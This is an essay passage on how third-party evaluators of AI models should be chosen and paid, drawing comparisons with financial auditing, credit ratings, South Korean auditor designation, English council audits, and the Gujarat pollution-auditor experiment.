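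Philanthropy fills much of the gap. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That one evaluator raised more than Koivula and Tlaie's formula would have collected from any single company, on their figures. Donors can support a few well-known groups generously, but they choose which ones and can stop giving. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that the field needs "a viable business model".

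### Government institutes as auditors

A public body could also do the testing itself. Anthropic once favoured something close to this, recommending in comments to the US government that outside testing be compulsory before a model's release, either through a central third party such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or by giving researchers direct access (Anthropic, 2023). On its page *Red teaming and model evaluations*, the company calls for more money for NIST and a larger role for democratic governments.

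The United States already has a body for this purpose, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, but its position is weak. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that CAISI works through voluntary agreements, focuses largely on national security risks, and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers cannot shop for a favorable opinion, because the country has no rival government institute, but they can decline to take part.

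In February 2025 the institute also picked Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale and the institute would develop the tests together, and developers could take them voluntarily and decide whether to share the results with the government. Although a public body had chosen it, Scale still had a commercial reason to keep developers happy, because its main business is supplying training data for AI and the firms it would test were its natural customers.

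A fellow's memo in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes evaluators without that problem. The memo concerns Executive Order 14409, which created a classified assessment of how good models are at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps write the benchmarks, and its director alone decides which models cross the threshold. The government then asks for up to 30 days of access to those models before the developer releases them to selected partners.

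The fellow would put federally funded research centres between the developer and the NSA. These are nonprofit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work for government agencies under contracts that restrict outside work. A developer would volunteer a model, and the Department of Defense would assign a centre to test it. The developer would give the centre access, and the centre would run the tests in isolated computing environments and keep full logs. It would report whether the model exceeds the threshold, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA director would still make the decision. As a starting point, the fellow suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

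Because developers couldn't fund these centres, *q* × *V* with respect to the developer would be close to zero. The centres would depend on their government sponsors instead, and the same department would assign the work and contain the agency that used the result.

### Does the government know enough to choose?

According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the people who build and stress-test the leading AI models are "almost entirely outside government". Anthropic made a similar point in its 2023 comments, saying that people skilled in attacking models work almost exclusively in private labs. Raji and colleagues add that the US Food and Drug Administration, in assessing medical AI devices, largely deferred to the companies' own benchmarks, which rested on limited past data.

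Scale AI used this shortage to promote its own service, claiming in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that a government testing operation would be costly, slow to build and unlikely to meet demand. The company had an interest in saying so, but public auditing would indeed need many staff. Stein and colleagues estimate, as a rough first approximation, that a big jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might require hundreds of public employees for AI auditing, as in nuclear safety. By comparison, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 US bill, would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts.

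Defenders of public selection reply that governments can hire better if they try. The Institute for Progress itself regards NIST as a suitable home for a testing team because it has flexible hiring rules and relatively high pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a stronger CAISI with special hiring powers, competitive salaries and sustained funding. The UK AISI's successful attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards suggests that this can work.

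Choosing auditors also takes fewer people than doing the audits. A small office could run a lottery, enforce conflict-of-interest rules and hire outside specialists to judge which auditors qualify. The European AI Office already buys advice from METR on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Officials would still need enough knowledge to recognize poor audits, and without technical staff the office would mostly be checking paperwork.

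Delay is a good argument against appointing an auditor for each new model, but a weak one against public selection itself. If the regulator selects an auditor for each model, the auditor may arrive after the release decision. The fellow who proposed the research centres concedes that an extra assessor adds time, and 30 days is already short. An auditor appointed for several years can be in place before the next model exists and can return at short notice, much as an auditor hired by the developer could.

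### Capture and political pressure

Public officials can have a stake in what an audit finds. A government that promotes its national AI industry may not want a damaging report about its leading company, and a government that dislikes a company may be eager for one. Auditors who depend on officials for work will notice what those officials want.

The incentive model also applies to the official, but an agency that makes all of an auditor's appointments can take away more income than any one developer can. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor serves five developers and that each relationship is worth $6 million. An angry developer can take away $6 million if the developers choose, while a single agency that makes all five appointments can take away $30 million. A one-in-ten chance of losing all that work after a report the agency disliked would cost the auditor $3 million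 on average, which is as much pressure as an even chance of losing one developer's work.

This is a good reason to prefer a lottery or fixed terms to appointment at an official's discretion, and to keep the body that picks auditors from setting the standard or acting on the findings. The fellow's memo objects to the NSA's double role because nobody outside can correct its errors. Raji and colleagues suggest that an oversight board could be part of a public agency or a separate public interest institution. Separation would help only if the board's budget were also hard to cut. CAISI's experience is discouraging, because the current administration reorganised it and industry sources described it as "sidelined".

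Developers may gain influence over the regulator too, because they know more than its officials and can offer them better-paid jobs. Capture of the regulator would also do more damage than capture of one auditor, since it would affect every audit. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They still want the government to understand automated AI research better, which it can hardly do without some technical staff of its own.

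### Would developers tell an appointed auditor less?

Developers could respond to an unwanted auditor by sharing only what the law demands. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes inside the company. Similarly, credit rating agencies paid by the companies they rate get better access to private information, according to HKUST's *When Credit Ratings Predict Fraud* (2025).

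Some of this reluctance comes from fear of leaks, which legislators can reduce. US agencies may have to release documents under the Freedom of Information Act, so IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes exempting sensitive commercial information held by CAISI. Developers could then more safely hand over details of their training methods, but journalists would find it harder to find out whether the government had ignored what it learned, unless the auditor could publish its conclusions separately.

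Bauer-Kahan reaches the opposite conclusion from O'Shaughnessy. She thinks the danger is that companies will test for show, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both could be right about different companies. A developer that wants to find its own faults would probably tell a trusted evaluator more than an inspector, while one that wants to reassure the public would tell either of them little unless it had to.

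Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can avoid a strict auditor by declining to take part. For public selection to work, developers must therefore be required to accept audits, and auditors must have the right to demand evidence. The European Commission, for example, can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. CAISI has only agreements with developers, and a developer that disliked its testers could let its agreement lapse.

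## Evidence from financial auditing and credit rating

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, but in several cases someone else has made the choice. These cases provide some evidence about how audits change when the company doesn't choose its auditor. AI safety lacks the settled rules that company accounts have, which limits how much of this evidence applies to it.

### How company audits work

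A company whose shares trade on a US exchange must publish yearly financial statements, and an outside accounting firm gives an opinion on them. The opinion offers reasonable assurance that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to an investor. To form the opinion, auditors inspect records, ask third parties to confirm balances, test transactions in detail, and often check the internal controls meant to prevent errors and fraud, according to *Auditor Independence*, a law review article on the US rules.

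A company pays for its own audit. Since 2002, US law has left the choice of auditor to the audit committee, a group of board members, so that managers do not hire the people who review their figures. This separation is incomplete in practice. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013) cites a field study in which managers still had a strong influence on the choice. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit under government oversight, inspects the accounting firms. It is the model for the proposed "auditor of auditors" in AI.

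Defenders of this arrangement argue mainly that auditors want to protect their reputations. An accounting firm with many clients has little reason to help one of them cheat, because a scandal could drive away the others. The argument is weaker for AI evaluators, since they have few possible clients. It also assumes that clients want an auditor known for strictness. Companies often do, because investors are wary of accounts without a credible audit, but Scholl doubts that buyers of AI care as much about this.

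Accountants also have a rulebook, called generally accepted accounting principles in the United States. If an auditor approves figures that break the rules, the company may later have to correct and reissue them, and researchers can count these restatements. AI evaluators have no agreed rule about how much help with a toxin is too much, or how hard to push a model before concluding that it won't give any. Evidence from accounting can therefore show how auditors respond to the people who hire them, but not what a good AI audit would look like.

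### Enron and the rules that followed

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in 2001, when it was the seventh-largest US company by market value. It had made its debts look smaller by moving liabilities into separate entities that it owned, and had recorded some assets at market values that may have been too high. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, mentioned none of these problems in its audit opinions. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other services to Enron, and it expected its total fees to grow to about $100 million a year.

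Many people concluded that Andersen had kept quiet to protect its income from Enron. That is plausible, but no court established it. The US Supreme Court overturned Andersen's criminal conviction in 2005 without considering the conflict of interest, and by then the firm had already stopped auditing public companies. The case counts against the argument that concern for reputation keeps auditors careful, because the scandal ruined Andersen and the prospect of ruin had not been enough to make the firm careful.

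Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB to inspect accounting firms and set auditing standards. Until then the accounting profession had largely regulated itself through its own association. The Act also restricted the consulting work that a firm could do for a company it audits. The company's audit committee must approve in advance all services the company buys from its auditor, and the company must disclose to investors what it pays for them. The partner who leads an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the firm can stay.

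After Enron, Congress did not change who picks and pays the audit firm. Bae and colleagues list several academics who wanted to go further and give the choice to regulators, stock exchanges or independent trusts acting for shareholders.

The limits on consulting, which have no equivalent in AI auditing, reduced the conflict without removing it. Other services made up 18% of what US public companies paid their auditors in 2021, compared with about 52% for Enron, an unusual client, in 2000. Audit firms can still sell their clients tax advice, for example, and some of these services recur every year. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, alleged that PricewaterhouseCoopers had broken the independence rules in nineteen engagements for fifteen companies.

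There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study that compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it was not allowed to inspect, who typically audited foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection produced better audits, though the two groups worked in different countries, which may explain part of the gap. An AI regulator could inspect auditors in the same way and still let developers choose them, but its inspectors would need the auditors' test records and a standard for judging those records.

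### Rotation and opinion shopping

The results on partner rotation are less encouraging. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found relatively few benefits, except that companies issued more restatements in the first two years after a new partner took over. The additional restatements suggest that the new partner caught errors the old one had let through.

The knowledge lost when auditors change would probably matter more in AI than in accounting, because a developer's training systems and internal tools may exist nowhere else, while financial books come in a familiar format. Evidence from accounting suggests that the gain from rotation would be modest.

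Opinion shopping is hard to study because researchers can see the opinion a company received, but not the one a rejected auditor would have given. Companies also change auditors for innocent reasons, such as a lower fee. Much of the evidence is therefore indirect. Bae and colleagues cite several studies in which stronger competition between auditors was associated with lower audit quality. According to another study they cite, firms win audit bids by showing that they share the client's views and are flexible. A 2004 laboratory experiment by Mayhew and Pike also supported the idea that letting clients hire their auditors harms independence, but an experiment leaves out much of what shapes a real audit, such as professional standards.

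The market for large audits is also very concentrated. Four firms audited 88% of the largest group of US-listed companies in 2022, according to *Auditor Independence*. A company in a dispute with one of them has three obvious alternatives, and some of those may be barred from auditing it because they already sell it consulting services. The market for evaluating the most capable AI models may well become just as concentrated, so developers' ability to switch auditors could matter less than their threat not to hire one.

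### South Korea, where the regulator picks some auditors

Until 1984, South Korea's professional institute of accountants assigned auditors to companies. Critics thought audit quality was low because auditors had no incentive to improve, so the country let companies choose their auditors. Critics then blamed low quality on competition between auditors. In 1991 the financial regulator began choosing auditors for selected companies, a practice called designation. Other companies still chose their own.

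The regulator mostly selected companies with a motive to pressure their auditors, for example because they had a lot of debt or had changed auditors for unacceptable reasons. It ranked accounting firms by a score based mainly on their size, and ranked the companies by their assets. It then paired the highest-scoring firm with the largest company, the next firm with the next company, and so on, returning to the top of the list of firms when it reached the end. Bae and colleagues write that a company could hardly predict which auditor it would get.

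Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they mostly look at discretionary accruals. Accruals are entries for money that a company has earned or owes but has not yet received or paid, and some of them depend on managers' judgment. If customers owe a company $100 million, it reports $3 million more profit by assuming that 2% will go unpaid rather than 5%. Researchers estimate what a company's accruals would normally be and treat the rest as discretionary. Large discretionary accruals may mean that managers inflated profits and the auditor let them.

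Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found significantly lower discretionary accruals at companies with designated auditors than at companies that chose freely, and concluded that designation improves audits. Bae and colleagues, studying 1993 to 2008, reproduced this result, but it changed when they also compared designated companies with themselves in years when they had chosen their own auditors. In that comparison, designated auditors worked fewer hours, and discretionary accruals were larger in absolute terms. Most other measures showed no clear difference, although designated companies were more likely to report a small loss, which suggests stricter auditing. A later version of the study by Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) again found no improvement.

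This is the best direct evidence against the view that client choice corrupts audits, but it has two weaknesses. First, designation usually lasted only a year or two, so an auditor could still hope that the company would rehire it afterwards. That hope was uncertain, though, since companies changed auditors in 47% of cases when designation ended, compared with about 16% when they had chosen the auditor themselves. Results were also similar where designation lasted more than three years and the auditor had to leave anyway. The second and more serious weakness is that the regulator stepped in when a company looked troubled. The designated years may therefore have been the company's worst, and a stricter auditor could have helped without making the accounts look better than in calmer times. Bae and colleagues argue instead that troubled companies put the most pressure on auditors and should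 therefore show the largest benefit from designation.

The old scheme covered only companies that met one of the regulator's criteria. Under a broader scheme that began operating in 2020, a listed company chooses its own auditor for six years and the regulator designates one for the next three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, looked at earnings smoothing, in which a company reports steadier profits than its business produced, and linked the scheme to better reporting. A Korean study, *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* (2025), found that audit quality rose during designation and fell once it ended. But designated auditors did no better than freely chosen auditors who had served the same number of years, except where the designated auditors had put in more work.

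One explanation is that a new auditor helps, whoever picks it. Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* describes a study by the Korean Accounting Association in which the improvement came mainly in the year before designation, when the old auditor was still in place. Average discretionary accruals fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019. Companies took this as proof that the improvement comes from replacing the auditor and that designation is unnecessary. Presumably both the old auditor and the company knew that a new auditor would soon examine the books. Chung, in *Selective mandatory auditor rotation and audit quality*, found a similar pattern under the older rules. After the law passed, accruals fell at companies that were likely to be forced to change auditors.

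AI regulators could use this effect fairly cheaply. A developer might choose its evaluator for a few years, knowing that a public body would then appoint the next one. The successor would need to see the first evaluator's test records and, ideally, the old models. Otherwise the first evaluator would have little reason to fear its successor's scrutiny.

Designation cost Korean companies money. The Accounting Association's figures for companies under the periodic scheme were:

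| Year | Average audit fee (million won) | Average audit hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, before the scheme applied | 136.2 | 1,696 |
| 2020 | 197.3 | 2,025 |
| 2021 | 229.7 | 2,193 |

Average audit fees rose by 69% in two years and average hours by 29%. The scheme covered 220 companies in 2020 and 593 in 2021, so the averages may not describe the same companies throughout. Still, auditors charged more per hour, probably because a company that can't choose its auditor has less bargaining power. Companies also complained of unreasonable demands for documents. An AI developer that must accept an appointed evaluator would be in the same position, and a public fee scale would be one way to protect it.

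The opposite problem appeared when companies regained the freedom to choose their auditors in 2023. *Does Excellence in Corporate Governance Restrain Audit Fee Discounting* (2025) found significant fee discounts at companies that had just left designation, though the discounts were smaller at companies with an audit committee. Herald Business (2026) reported that large accounting firms were undercutting each other to win big clients. Asia Economy's *Falling Audit Fees for Listed Companies... FSS Vows Zero Tolerance* reported that the average fee for listed companies fell from 265 million won in 2023 to 246 million won in 2026, and that the regulator warned audit hours were falling too. Cheaper audits are welcome if firms have become more efficient, but the regulator does not seem to think they have.

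South Korea is still deciding how much to rely on designated auditors. Designation covered 50.5% of listed companies in 2021, and the Accounting Association itself called for a lighter system. The government has since let three companies with strong governance put off designation for three years, and it plans to review the periodic scheme from scratch in 2028, according to Asia Economy's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral*. But it is designating auditors for troubled companies more often. Asia Economy's *1,971 Companies Had Designated Auditors Last Year...Up for Third Consecutive Year* (2026) attributes the rise to 1,446 cases in which the regulator had a specific reason to step in. A government plan summarised in Samil PwC's *GAAS* (2026) would also make designation a penalty when an auditor works too few hours.

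The Korean method of matching works because any large accounting firm can audit almost any large company under the same rules. In 2025 the regulator divided 1,971 companies among 51 firms. AI evaluators are too specialised to be matched this way. An AI regulator would also struggle to tell whether its scheme worked. Korean researchers disagree about designation, but they can base their arguments on accruals, and AI safety has no comparable measure.

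### English councils and the shortage of auditors

Central appointment has limits, as local auditing in England illustrates. The Audit Commission, a public body, audited local councils until 2015, when the government abolished it and let councils appoint their own firms, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Spending watchdog warns on backlog of audit opinions in local government*. Most councils instead joined a national scheme run by a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA). PSAA appoints the auditors, sets a scale of fees and collects the money, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25*, so councils in the scheme neither chose their auditor nor negotiated its fee.

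The audits then fell badly behind. *Local audit crisis requires urgent attention, warns NAO*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that 88% of the opinions on the 2021/22 accounts missed the November 2022 deadline. Of the 467 bodies in the scheme, 161 still had no opinion for the previous year and ten had none for 2018/19. By September 2023, 918 opinions were overdue, according to the Local Government Association, which represents councils. The UK government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England* (2026) reports that only 1% of local bodies published their audited 2022/23 accounts by the original deadline.

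The delays also affected the national accounts. *Council audit backlog prevents national accounts sign off* (Eichler, 2025) reported that the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, had refused to approve the government's consolidated accounts for a second year. Only 16 of 407 English councils had supplied adequate audited data.

The Local Government Association blames a small number of firms and a shortage of qualified staff, among other things. *Audit costs have 'risen dramatically' among councils, research reveals* (Lepone, 2025) reports that academics at the University of Sheffield blame the end of the Audit Commission. These explanations are compatible, since the Commission carried out audits itself, while PSAA can only appoint firms that are willing to do the work. The figures don't suggest that central appointment caused the shortage. They measure delay, so they don't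 show whether the appointed auditors were stricter than ones the councils would have picked.

The government cleared the backlog by setting deadlines for councils to publish their accounts with an audit opinion, even if the auditor had not finished. A ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2026) reports that 84% of opinions met the first deadline and over 91% met the one in February 2026. But an auditor that runs out of time can issue a disclaimer, which states that it could not reach an opinion. PSAA's *May 2026 update* (2026) reports 433 opinions on the 2024/25 accounts by the end of March. Only 185 were clean, and 240 were either disclaimers or qualified opinions, which express reservations.

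A law that required an outside audit before each AI model's release could produce the same result. If the number of competent evaluators didn't grow, developers would either wait or release models with reports that contained few conclusions. Legislators would need to decide in advance whether a disclaimer counts as an audit. If it does, a developer could benefit from giving its evaluator too little time.

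England is rebuilding its public audit capacity. A 2026 Act creates a Local Audit Office, which will appoint auditors and oversee the quality of their work, according to the UK government's *Local audit reform*. Under the government's *Local Audit Transition Plan*, public bodies are also expected to carry out some audits themselves. The office could fall back on these bodies if too few private firms wanted the work. An AI regulator might need such a fallback even more.

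### Skilled-person reviews

British financial regulators can also order occasional reviews of banks and other regulated firms under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm, investigates a particular concern, such as whether a bank's checks against money laundering work. The regulator decides what the review must cover, and either appoints the reviewer itself or approves one the bank proposes. The bank normally pays in both cases, and the regulator receives the report.

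This may suit AI better than the annual company audit does, because the regulator can start with one clear question instead of a complete rulebook. After a security breach, for example, it could appoint a group that knows the subject to assess whether the developer's monitoring would catch the same attack again. The small number of evaluators would also matter less, since only a few developers would be under review at any time.

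The tool depends on a regulator that already supervises the firm closely enough to know when something is wrong. Most AI developers don't report regularly to a supervisor as banks do. Reviewers appointed by the regulator may still have conflicts of interest, because they may also do other work for the banks they examine. The reports are hard to compare because each review covers a different question, so it is difficult to tell whether reviewers are stricter when the regulator appoints them than when the bank proposes them.

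### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Rating agencies used to earn their money by selling ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s the large American agencies began to charge the issuer, the company or institution that sells the bond. A common explanation is that investors could easily copy ratings without paying. AI audit findings are just as easy to copy, so an evaluator that relied on selling its reports to users would probably have the same problem.

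Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's made the change. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

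This is good evidence that payment affects judgment, since the bonds were the same. It doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, because Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before. It also can't separate the effect of being paid by the issuer from the effect of being chosen by it, since an issuer that pays an agency can often switch to another.

Raji and colleagues cite a study in which rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with the client. Agencies paid by issuers also get better private information, so contact seems to bring both knowledge and bias. Evaluators who work inside an AI company for months would be subject to both effects.

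After highly rated mortgage securities failed in the 2008 financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that issuers no longer choose their own rating agencies. A board overseen by the SEC would have assigned an agency to give the first rating of each structured finance product, a security built from a pool of loans. The issuer would still have paid for the rating. The Senate passed the amendment in 2010, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a requirement that the SEC study the matter first.

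The resulting section of the Dodd-Frank Act left the SEC to judge what was necessary, although Bae and colleagues describe it as a requirement to remove the issuer's control. SEC staff published a study in 2012, and the SEC did not adopt an assignment system. Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might think the government endorsed the assigned ratings.

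The worry about endorsement is stronger for AI. Investors can eventually compare ratings with defaults, but the public can't check verdicts about rare catastrophes in the same way, and might reasonably assume that a regulator that picked a model's evaluator was vouching for the model. A mechanical rule like South Korea's would weaken that impression, because no official would have chosen the evaluator.

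## Evidence from safety and environmental inspection

Researchers who study company accounts must judge audits by indirect signs such as accruals. Pollution audits are easier to check, because a second inspector can sample the same chimney a few days later and compare the readings. Four economists used such repeat readings in India to test what happens when factories stop choosing and paying their auditors.

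### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Originally the factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict because a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

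Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the system produced unreliable information (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

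The study covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. The researchers and the board moved 233 of them, picked at random, to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit, measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

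The fourth change, made in the second year, tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, so a score of zero meant that the two readings agreed. They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee the same.

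Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the backchecks found 59% over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. The auditors were apparently inventing readings that were legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

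Across all pollutants, about 56% of backcheck readings at plants under the old system were within the limit, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors' dust readings still clustered just below the limit more than the backcheck readings did.

Pollution itself also fell. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in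 the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they thought the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The board rarely threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant was slightly over a limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed factories' behavior only where the factories feared the penalty.

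### Why the experiment does not isolate selection

Raji and colleagues cite this trial in support of taking both selection and payment away from the audited company. Strictly, it supports making all four changes together. Every plant in the new system got an assigned auditor, payment from a pool, a higher fee and backchecks at the same time, so comparing it with the old system shows only their combined effect. Isolating the effect of selection would have required another group of plants with assigned auditors and no other change. Duflo and colleagues considered the sample too small to divide in that way.

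The researchers have some evidence about the separate parts of the new system. When auditors began to earn bonuses for accuracy, the pollution they reported at new-system plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently backchecked also reported more accurately at old-system plants, where the factory still chose them. This hints that backchecks can help without any change in who selects the auditor. Neither result comes from random assignment, and the researchers call the one on backchecks tentative.

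A lack of competence can largely be ruled out as an explanation. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. The firms were able to measure pollution properly and did so when they had a financial incentive.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would have been weak alone. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover laboratory tests still has a reason to skip them. Without backchecks, an auditor paid a generous fee can pocket the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. With backchecks but no assignment, a reputation for leniency is still valuable because factories can seek out lenient firms. In the incentive model above, assignment lowers *q* and backchecks raise *p*.

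South Korea offers a rough comparison. Its regulator chose the auditors of some companies, but the companies still paid them, and Bae and colleagues found no clear improvement. The two cases differ in too many ways to settle the matter, but they fit the view that changing who chooses auditors does less on its own than when combined with changes to how auditors are paid and checked.

Gujarat made random assignment of auditors permanent in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now allocates the auditors, so neither factories nor officials can influence the match, and factories again pay for their audits, at a fixed price. J-PAL reports no accuracy figures for the statewide scheme. Such figures would have helped show how much payment from the central pool had mattered.

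India's national government has since adopted a similar idea. Its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 assign projects to auditors at random and bar them from projects where they have earlier consulting or family ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

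The same team also tested more frequent government inspections in Gujarat, which were not an easy substitute. The team's project report, reproduced by the grants database Grantome, concludes that the extra inspections improved compliance only modestly. The board had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up.

The backcheck is the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy for AI. The engineering colleges that did the backchecks could arrive unannounced, used the same equipment as the auditors, and compared readings with limits fixed in law. An AI developer might replace its model before a second evaluator saw it, and even if it didn't, the second evaluator could reasonably disagree with the first about how to test it.

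### Garages that compete for car owners

Emissions tests on cars show what can happen when the customer picks the inspector but can't bargain over the fee. Most US states that require the tests license private garages to do them, and many fix the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and a garage that failed a car was more likely to lose that customer if rivals were close.

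Garages can cheat, for example by making a temporary adjustment that gets a car through the test without fixing the fault, or by testing a clean car in place of a dirty one. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

Bennett and colleagues found it very unlikely that the link between competition and pass rates had an innocent explanation, such as newer cars in areas with many garages. They also used a change in New York's testing policy. The state gives cars built before 1996 an exhaust test, which mechanics can manipulate fairly easily, but since 2004 it has checked newer cars through their onboard computers. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easier to manipulate.

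The likely explanation for the leniency is that car owners choose their garage and garages want to keep them as customers. A garage earns little from the test itself but may win repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. Lack of access can't explain the leniency, because the garage has the whole car in front of it, and incompetence can't easily explain why pass rates rise with the number of rival garages. A fixed fee removes haggling over the price of an audit, but an inspector can still want the customer to come back.

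Newly opened garages were the most likely to be lenient under competition, and each additional rival up to the sixth increased leniency. This counts against Hadfield and Clark's proposal to have enough private regulators for clients to switch easily. They would presumably reply that the government should revoke the licences of lenient firms. Bennett and colleagues agree that competition does this kind of harm when the state can't monitor inspectors properly, and in New York the state had over 11,000 garages to monitor. An AI regulator would have fewer firms to monitor, but it would find their work harder to check.

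### Factory auditors in supply chains

Large brands often send auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) summarise their 2016 analysis of nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer violations when someone on the audit team had visited that supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

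Raji and colleagues cite this study for its finding about repeat visits, but its finding about training is just as relevant to AI. A poorly trained team appointed by a regulator may miss as much as a skilled team paid by the supplier. Payment, familiarity and competence each seem to matter, and changing who selects the auditor addresses only some of them.

Unlike in the Gujarat trial, nobody went back to count the true number of violations, which weakens the study. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories, and a factory may have fixed its problems between the first visit and the second. These explanations are less convincing for the finding about training, since there is no obvious reason why less trained teams would happen to visit safer factories.

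### PIP breast implants

In the European Union, the maker of a high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to check products. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies for some AI systems. In 1997 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, as its notified body. PIP then filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that it had not declared. French regulators stopped sales in 2010, after surgeons noticed unusual numbers of ruptures. By then around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

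In a 2017 judgment on a German patient's claim, the EU's Court of Justice described how TÜV Rheinland had monitored the maker of PIP breast implants. The certifier visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The court held that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland has no general duty to make surprise visits or examine records, but must act if it has evidence that a device may not comply.

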